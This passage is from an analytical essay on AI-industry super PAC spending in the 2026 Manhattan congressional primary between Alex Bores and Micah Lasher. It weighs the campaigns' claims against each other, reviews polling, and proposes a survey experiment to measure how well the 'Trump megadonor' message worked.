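A few weeks before the primary, Schlossberg claimed on X that bots and fake accounts were working against him for Bores. According to Nguyen's summary, Politico's New York staff verified at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting pro-Bores material in coordination, and found evidence suggesting a link to Larsen's group, You Can Push Back. The group declined to comment.

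This is narrower than Schlossberg's allegation of a bot army attacking a rival. The eight accounts praised Bores, and Politico's evidence pointed to a super PAC rather than to the campaign. But if the link is real, viewers saw what looked like posts by ordinary supporters but was in fact material from a billionaire's super PAC. Bores's allies could hardly defend this while objecting to Build American AI's influencer videos.

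Politico also had to ask Dream NYC and Jobs and Democracy whether they were responsible for the anonymous pro-Bores posts. As Nguyen points out, both had connections to Anthropic, so a reporter looking for the source had three tech-funded groups to check.

### Which replies answer the charge

The simplest defence is that Bores could not legally direct these groups. Nguyen writes that his campaign carefully avoided talking about the Anthropic-linked ones. This is a good answer to anyone who says Bores took their money, but it doesn't adequately address Lasher and Schlossberg's question of whether he would feel he owed the groups something, since a candidate can be grateful for help he did not arrange.

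It also does not cover donations to Bores's own campaign, which he could have refused. By June 4, Anthropic employees had made 56 contributions worth $186,000, according to Transformer. Google employees had given $73,800 and OpenAI employees $57,500. These are ordinary gifts under the legal limits, and small next to the super PAC money.

The order of events gave Bores a stronger reply. In his essay for The Nation, he pointed out that he had passed the RAISE Act the year before. The legislature approved it in June 2025, two months before Leading the Future launched and eight months before Jobs and Democracy bought its first ad for him. So nobody can say that this campaign money bought his position on AI. But it could still have influenced what he did in Congress, where he would have voted on rules that affect Anthropic.

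The weakest reply was Bores's line about "Trump disinformation." Larsen had given $3.5 million and people at Anthropic were paying for ads, and neither fact came from Trump. Bores's claim that OpenAI would welcome a win by any of his opponents was more plausible, though Lasher had supported the same AI law.

Jobs and Democracy said it was responding to an attack. Its spokesperson told The New Republic that candidates who want AI guardrails "shouldn't have to stand alone against Big Tech". Leading the Future claimed that Anthropic and its allies had started the spending war, but that was wrong in this race, at least. Leading the Future's ads against Bores began in December 2025, and Jobs and Democracy responded in February, after its opponents had spent $1.1 million, as Bloomberg Government reported.

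Leading the Future's version of events is defensible only if the story starts earlier. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, argued that the super PAC was a reaction to Anthropic's support for state AI laws (Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). That may be why the network exists, but supporting a bill is lobbying, and it is a stretch to say that it started the fight over campaign ads.

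The self-defence argument is convincing for the spending up to about June 10, when the two sides had spent similar amounts, but much less so for the last two weeks, when Bores's supporters spent roughly seven dollars for every new dollar against him. Carson also undercut the idea that the race was an emergency by telling the Associated Press that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that his side would "win either way". Kovacevich thought Public First Action wanted to be able to say it had elected a prominent champion of AI regulation, which would explain why it spent so much to choose between two supporters of the same law.

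Larsen also said his spending was a response to "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates", although the threats came from Leading the Future. Lasher suspected a cryptocurrency motive and pointed out that Bores had an "A" rating from a pro-crypto group, but the rating is weak evidence of what Larsen wanted. Both sides also had crypto backers. Andreessen Horowitz, the largest funder of the ads against Bores, was a major funder of crypto politics.

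Bores and Carson both rejected the idea that the contest was a corporate feud. Bores called it "one ideology versus another", and Carson spoke of "two philosophical movements" that each had wealthy supporters. The OpenAI employees who gave to Bores and to Dream NYC are some evidence for their view, because they were acting against the interests of their own company's president. But Anthropic employees gave about $4 million to the super PACs behind the pro-Bores ads. The pro-Bores side looks like a real movement, though an unusually large share of its known money came from one company's staff.

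### Whether the two kinds of money are alike

The two sides differ more in what they disclosed and in what they wanted than in whether they had something to gain.

| | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Think Big, which Leading the Future funds | Jobs and Democracy, You Can Push Back, Dream NYC |
| Spending | $8.16 million | About $19.4 million |
| Main known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, the Brockmans | Public First Action, Larsen, Anthropic employees |
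| The AI company's part | OpenAI says it gave nothing | Anthropic gave $20 million to the parent nonprofit, barred from election use |
| What voters could not see | Little about who funded the ads | Who funded Public First Action; Amodei's gift until July |
| Stated aim | One national standard in place of state laws | Federal rules that leave state laws alone until the federal ones are strong |
| Gifts to Trump's side | $25 million from the Brockmans, smaller sums from Andreessen and Horowitz | Not known for the unnamed donors |

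The "Trump megadonor" slogan combines two objections. One is that an ad from an interested industry deserves suspicion. That applies to both sides, and in dollar terms more to the side supporting Bores. Citation Needed notes that critics suspect Anthropic of backing rules that would help its own business. The RAISE Act's heaviest duties fall on the largest developers, so it doesn't fit the usual suspicion that big companies like regulation because it burdens small competitors. But Anthropic could still gain if the law made its rivals take precautions it was already paying for. Its employees may be entirely sincere about safety, but like Brockman they have money at stake.

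The critics' other objection, about Trump, rests on a real difference between the two sides' backers. Wimbish described Bores's opponents as "major Trump donors" and his supporters only as "certain wealthy AI figures". Lasher and Schlossberg attacked the AI and crypto money behind Bores without claiming that it came from Trump's donors. A Democrat who wanted to deny Trump's donors a victory had a reason to oppose Think Big that, on the known evidence, did not apply to Amodei or Ziegler.

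Nobody outside Public First Action can look up its donors' other gifts the way critics looked up the Brockmans'. The nonprofit's donors might all be loyal Democrats, or some might have given to Trump. Bores's side benefited from the attack on the Brockmans' giving, while the nonprofit's limited disclosure would have kept anyone from making a similar attack on its donors.

A Democrat who cared about party would also have been uncomfortable with some of the Public First network's spending. The network has a Republican arm and, by Citation Needed's count, spent $6.5 million supporting Republicans, a bit more than a quarter of its total. That is very different from giving $25 million to MAGA Inc., but it means Bores's biggest outside supporter was trying to elect members of Trump's party elsewhere. It did so for the same reason Leading the Future gave for supporting Democrats, which was to have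 friends in both parties.

The donors' politics matter for judging whether Think Big meant what it said about ICE, but much less for Schlossberg's question of whether a future regulator would be disinterested. That depends on who has helped the candidate and what those backers want from Congress. A company's money raises the same worry whether or not its executives voted for Trump.

On that question Bores was more open to criticism than Lasher. Leading the Future spent its money against Bores and did not report buying ads for any of his rivals, so Lasher benefited from the attacks without owing an AI company for its support. Campaign spending can make the politicians it helps feel indebted, and attacks on one politician can frighten others. Kovacevich described both effects as intended, with one network telling legislators that they would become targets if they pushed for regulation without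 the industry, and the other telling them that they could count on help if they did.

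## Whether the message worked with voters

Bores came second on June 23, 2026. Lasher had 39 percent of the vote and Bores 34 percent in the unofficial election-night count, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026), and The Information put the gap at about 5,000 votes. Bores's supporters say the attacks made him a contender. Leading the Future can reply that it set out to keep Bores out of Congress and that he lost. Polls provide some evidence for judging between these views, but very little on whether the words "Trump's megadonors" won Bores any votes.

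### From single digits to second place

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. This is plausible for a little-known state legislator, but the published polls of the four leading candidates can't confirm it because the earliest began in February 2026, two months after Think Big started attacking Bores.

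Several of the polls also came from people with an interest in the race. Public First Action shared Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026) with reporters. GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026) is a memo on a poll for George Conway's campaign. Schoen Cooperman Research's late-February figures are identical to those that Leading the Future gave Transformer as its own. Two later surveys had sponsors not involved in the race. Emerson College Polling (2026) conducted one for the television station PIX11, and Siena's research institute interviewed Democrats aged 50 and over for AARP (2026), a membership organisation for older Americans.

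| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Sample and margin of error | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 4–9 | Schoen Cooperman | 300, ±5.7 | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% | 33% |
| Feb 22–25 | Schoen Cooperman | 300, ±5.7 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% | 36% |
| Feb 25–Mar 2 | GQR | 500, ±4.4 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% | 33% |
| Feb 26–27 | Public Policy Polling | 608, none given | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | 30% |
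| Mar 9–13 | Hart Research | 404, ±5.0 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% | 31% |
| Apr 16–22 | Honan Strategy Group | 300, ±5.6 | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% | 23% |
| May 6–9 | Hart Research | 400, ±5.0 | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% | 28% |
| May 11–15 | Tavern Research | 910, ±4.1 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 9% | 28% |
| May 12–14 | GQR | 500, ±4.4 | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% | 20%, including "other" |
| May 16–17 | Emerson College Polling | 425, ±4.8 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
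| May 27–Jun 1 | Siena for AARP, ages 50+ | 416, ±5.0 | 21% | 32% | 9% | 13% | 21% |

The increase in the Bores column from 9 percent to 20 percent in under three weeks does not reliably show that his support grew, because polls with overlapping dates at the end of February put him at both 11 percent and 20 percent. That gap is too large for sampling error alone to explain, so the firms must have reached different kinds of people or asked in different ways. For example, Public Policy Polling named only the four leading candidates, while 11 percent of Schoen Cooperman's respondents chose somebody else.

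It is safer to compare polls by the same firm. Between March and May, Bores rose two points and Lasher six in Hart's polls. In GQR's polls, Bores rose fifteen and Lasher twelve, although the later poll also had fewer undecided voters. Schlossberg fell in both firms' polls. Lasher therefore gained about as much as Bores without a hostile super PAC to give him publicity. This looks more like voters moving toward the two experienced legislators than sympathy for Bores.

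Emerson's poll put Bores two points behind, effectively a tie. In the five weeks between that poll and the election-night count, Bores gained 14 points and Lasher gained 17. Viewers were also most likely to see ads about Trump's megadonors during those weeks. If the ads helped Bores, they did not help enough for him to win more late deciders than Lasher.

### The case that the attacks helped Bores

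Lis Smith, the New York strategist who had called the attention a gift, made the most modest version of the claim, telling Nguyen that Bores "wasn't exactly a well-known quantity" before the AI companies targeted him. Smith ran Pete Buttigieg's 2020 presidential campaign and had no evident stake in Bores's race.

Public Policy Polling's survey supports Smith's point about awareness. By the end of February, 80 percent of likely voters had seen, heard or read at least a little about Bores recently. But 56 percent described what they had learned as mostly negative, and 9 percent as mostly positive. Bores and Lasher each had a favourable rating of 25 percent, but Bores's unfavourable rating was 19 percent, compared with 9 percent for Lasher. The attacks had made Bores better known but had probably also made some people dislike him.

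Brad Carson of Public First nevertheless told Transformer that nearly $2 million in smears had resulted in Bores "leading the primary". That lead was one point in a poll from Carson's side.

A stronger claim is that hearing bad things about Bores made people more likely to vote for him. According to Nguyen, the Bores campaign's internal polling showed that voters who had heard negative information about him were more inclined to support him. The campaign had an interest in saying so, and it did not publish the questions, the sample or the numbers.

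Even if the finding is accurate, the attacks may not have caused the support. People who follow politics closely see more political advertising, and they were also more likely to have read about the RAISE Act or met Bores at a subway station. They could have preferred him for those reasons, and the campaign's poll would still have counted them as supporters who had heard the attacks.

Piper made the argument in more general terms on June 22, the day before the vote. Piper argued that Fairshake's $40 million campaign against Sherrod Brown had worked because few voters pay attention to cryptocurrency. Americans were starting to care a great deal about AI, so the same tactics would draw attention to an issue on which the industry was unpopular. Though a journalist with no part in the campaign, Piper had declared that the plan had failed "spectacularly" before the votes were counted, and the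 result makes that verdict hard to accept without qualification.

After the vote, Calvin told Axios that the backlash had "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin had a stake, since Encode AI campaigns for the kind of rules Bores wrote. Leading the Future did not celebrate, which Calvin took to mean that the group knew it was not responsible for the defeat. Asked about the loss, Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

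Vlasto may have had other reasons for restraint. The winner had co-sponsored the same AI law as Bores, and Leading the Future had just endorsed that law, so the group had little policy gain to announce. Gloating would also have given Bores's allies another quotation to use.

Carson was more cautious by then, and described the result to The Information as a "tactical defeat". Its writer Leo Schwartz called it a Pyrrhic victory for Leading the Future, because the network's interest in Bores had turned a quiet local race into national news. Bores said much the same in his concession speech, where he said the example set that night was "not the one they intended". Schwartz and Bores may be right about the national effect, but that would not show that the attacks won Bores votes in Manhattan.

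### The case that the attacks worked

Leading the Future spent $8.16 million against Bores, and he lost. The close margin makes it more plausible that the spending affected the outcome. If Lasher won by 5,000 votes, about 2,500 people switching from Lasher to Bores would have produced a tie. Two ads about Palantir and ICE could have made that much difference without being very persuasive.

Bores's own allies released a poll that showed signs of damage among older voters. In February, Public Policy Polling found that 26 percent of voters over 65 had an unfavourable opinion of Bores and 15 percent a favourable one. Among voters aged 45 and under, 40 percent were favourable and 10 percent unfavourable. In each group, 58 percent had heard mostly bad things about him. Younger voters seem to have disregarded this, or liked Bores enough for other reasons, while older voters did not.

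Only 5 percent of voters over 65 had an unfavourable view of Lasher, and three quarters had no opinion of him, so older voters were not hostile to ambitious Assembly members in general. The subgroups are small, at roughly 180 younger and 240 older respondents, but the difference between older voters' views of Lasher and Bores is large.

An analysis for AARP found that people aged 50 and over had cast 72 to 74 percent of the votes in recent congressional primaries in the district. Siena's poll for AARP, which ended three weeks before the primary, had Lasher leading Bores by 11 points in that age group. Bores would have needed a very large lead among younger voters to make up for that.

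One volunteer who canvassed for Bores later described talking to a middle-aged woman in Stuyvesant Town, a large housing complex on the East Side. The woman did not expect to vote for him, because of what she had heard about Palantir and about Anthropic's support for his campaign. After discussing both subjects with the volunteer for about ten minutes, she had become suspicious of Leading the Future. This is a supporter's account of one conversation, but it suggests that both the Palantir ads and the counter-charge about Bores's backers were losing him votes. It also suggests that a doubtful voter could be persuaded, though a campaign can't spend ten minutes with everyone.

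Bores's loss does not prove that the donor message failed, because it could have won him several thousand votes and still left him short. The result shows only that the message did not help him enough to overcome Lasher's advantages.

### Lasher's other advantages

Former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to help Lasher, according to Rogelberg. Bloomberg was the sole funder of Stand For New York, the super PAC that supported Lasher. Together with Think Big's spending, this comes to about $18 million supporting Lasher or opposing Bores. The groups supporting Bores spent about $19.4 million. Outside money was therefore roughly even, and it would be misleading to say that billionaires simply outspent Bores.

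Local party leaders also supported Lasher. Nadler, who had once employed him, endorsed him on February 9, as Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026) records. Governor Hochul, for whom Lasher had been director of policy, also endorsed him, as did the city comptroller and the Manhattan borough president. Bores had the backing of several large unions and Carolyn Maloney, who represented the Upper East Side in Congress for decades.

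Lasher easily won the Upper West Side, where he and Nadler had their base. He also won many precincts on the Upper East Side, which observers had expected to go to Bores, who represented part of it in the Assembly. Bores did best in areas with younger residents, such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards.

In early March, bettors on prediction markets gave Lasher what Transformer called a hefty lead, when Think Big had spent less than a quarter of its eventual total. The markets could have been wrong, and most polls at the time had Lasher well behind Schlossberg, but the betting suggests that Lasher did not need an $8 million attack on Bores to be the favourite.

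Lasher's position on AI may have been the biggest obstacle to the donor message. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. When an interviewer asked Bores to name a policy disagreement between them, he could not. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

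A voter could believe everything Bores said about Trump's donors and still choose Lasher, who had not sided with them and had no AI company spending money to elect him. Lasher was arguably the more natural choice for a Democrat who disliked all AI money in elections.

Bores's rivals also opposed Trump at least as loudly as he did. City & State (2026) quotes Lasher promising on election night to help Democrats "take on the madman in the White House", and Conway had built his whole campaign on impeachment.

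### How much voters cared about AI

AI was unpopular in 2026, but few people put it near the top of their concerns. Rogelberg cites an NBC News poll from March in which 57 percent of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. She also cites a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, the firm of the Democratic data analyst David Shor. In that survey, AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39 issues.

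Kovacevich told Rogelberg he was not convinced that AI was a top priority for voters. As the head of a technology trade group he has some interest in that conclusion, but the ranking supports him, since it placed AI below twenty-eight other issues. The ranking is also compatible with Piper's statement that Americans were beginning to care, because concern about an issue can rise quickly and still be low compared with other concerns.

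These are national figures, and Manhattan Democrats had heard far more about AI than most Americans. The AARP poll doesn't provide local figures on AI, because AI was not among the issues respondents could choose. In that poll, 49 percent chose "threats to democracy" as the most important issue in deciding their vote. The next most common choice, prices and the cost of living, got 9 percent.

In Public Policy Polling's survey, 89 percent of likely primary voters disapproved of Trump, so a message tying AI law to him could appeal to nearly all of them, even those who did not care about AI law. AI's low rank is good evidence that voters did not treat the primary as a referendum on AI, but weaker evidence that the donor message failed.

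### Why the effect cannot be isolated

Measuring the message's effect would require comparing voters who heard it with otherwise similar voters who did not. The campaign did not allow such a comparison, because television ads reached the whole district at once and every kind of publicity grew at about the same time.

Bores began buying ads on May 11. Think Big's spending more than tripled between early May and the vote, the pro-Bores groups overtook it, and the candidates held televised debates on June 4 and June 9. Press coverage doesn't provide a separate measure of the message's effect either, because it followed the spending on both sides. Nguyen writes that national outlets began covering the race as a contest between OpenAI and Anthropic after the Jobs and Democracy PAC joined in February.

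The June 4 debate is a small example of the problem. Fortune (2026) reported that one commercial break contained an ad against Bores and two for him. If a viewer decided to vote for him that night, pollsters couldn't tell which of the three ads was responsible, or whether the debate was.

The polls were also poorly timed for judging whether the message worked. The last one in the table ended on June 1, and about two thirds of the super PAC money for and against Bores appeared in reports filed after June 4. Neither Public Policy Polling nor AARP asked what people thought of Leading the Future's donors.

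### An experiment that could isolate it

In a survey experiment, unlike in the campaign's polling, researchers could randomly assign which messages each person hears. Democrats in the district have already heard most of the arguments, so researchers would do better to recruit likely primary voters in similar districts elsewhere and show them two invented candidates modelled on Bores and Lasher. Everyone would read the same short biographies before seeing their assigned messages.

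| Group | What respondents see after the biographies | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Nothing further | A baseline |
| Attack only | An ad accusing the Bores-like candidate of profiting from ICE | The damage the ad does, compared with no attack |
| AI donors | The ad, then a message that AI executives paid for it | Whether knowing about industry money undoes the damage |
| Trump donors | The ad, then a message that AI executives who are Trump megadonors paid for it | What Trump's name adds to the industry message |
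| Both sides' donors | The ad, the Trump donor message, then news that AI and crypto donors also support the candidate | How much of the benefit survives the counter-charge |

Respondents would then say how they would vote, how they felt about each candidate and whether they believed the ad. Because the groups would differ only by chance and by what they saw, a difference in their answers would be a fair estimate of the extra message's effect.

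The design also separates two claims that Bores's supporters tended to treat as one. If the candidate does better in the Trump donor group than in the attack-only group, the message repairs some of the attack's harm. The attack has backfired only if he does better than he would have without it. The campaign's internal polling was supposed to show a backfire, but the public evidence is at most consistent with the message repairing some of the harm.

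Such a study would have to be large. Suppose about 30 percent of respondents support the candidate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, researchers would need roughly 1,300 people in each group, or 6,500 across all five. The largest poll in the primary had 910 respondents. The gap between Lasher and Bores was also about five points, so a smaller study could miss an effect big enough to decide the election.

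The survey would still be an imperfect copy of a campaign. Respondents have to watch the ad, while viewers at home can leave the room, and an opinion given two minutes after a message may fade within a week. Interviewing the same people again several days later would help with the fading. No survey can reproduce six months of repetition, but this one could show whether mentioning Trump adds anything to the simpler statement that AI executives paid for the ad.

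### From the primary to the midterms

On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, won his race for the Utah state Senate after months of criticising AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money. Axios reports that the White House had earlier pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. His victory shows that a candidate can attack AI money and win, but he was appealing to Utah Republicans, and criticising Trump's donors would have been an odd choice there. His win is therefore better evidence for the broad argument about concentrated money than for the argument about Trump's donors that Bores used in Manhattan.

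In another Utah race, by contrast, Representative Blake Moore won although he did not oppose a proposed data centre outright. His opponent, state legislator Karianne Lisonbee, had tried to make the project a central issue.

In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone, but predicted heavier spending by November. Much of that spending had not come by October 26. Leading the Future had by then spent $7.4 million on general election races, and its network still held $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. Only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races.

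Other candidates had little opportunity to copy Bores, because his message was a reply to attack ads and Leading the Future spent no money opposing any other candidate for Congress that year. A Democrat could still have used the Brockmans' donations against an opponent the network supported. But no prominent candidate is known to have made "Trump's megadonors" a main theme between July and November, so the midterms did not provide a second test of the message.

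The industry still did poorly in November. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. Public First, the rival network, called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Democrats won control of Congress that night, so many Republicans lost whether or not an AI group had helped them.

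Where AI did affect the vote, data centres seem to have mattered more than donors. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that anger over data centres had helped Democrats in important races.

Politicians and the super PACs still acted as though AI money had become a liability. Sledge reported in late October that the groups were changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. In June, according to The Information, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, was already trying to direct technology donations to fellow Democrats in small amounts, because he thought voters would mind them less if they were not "billionaire-size". Cooper Teboe, a strategist who works with Liccardo, expected every candidate to have to explain where they stood on AI. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue". That claim is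 easier to support than the one about his own vote.
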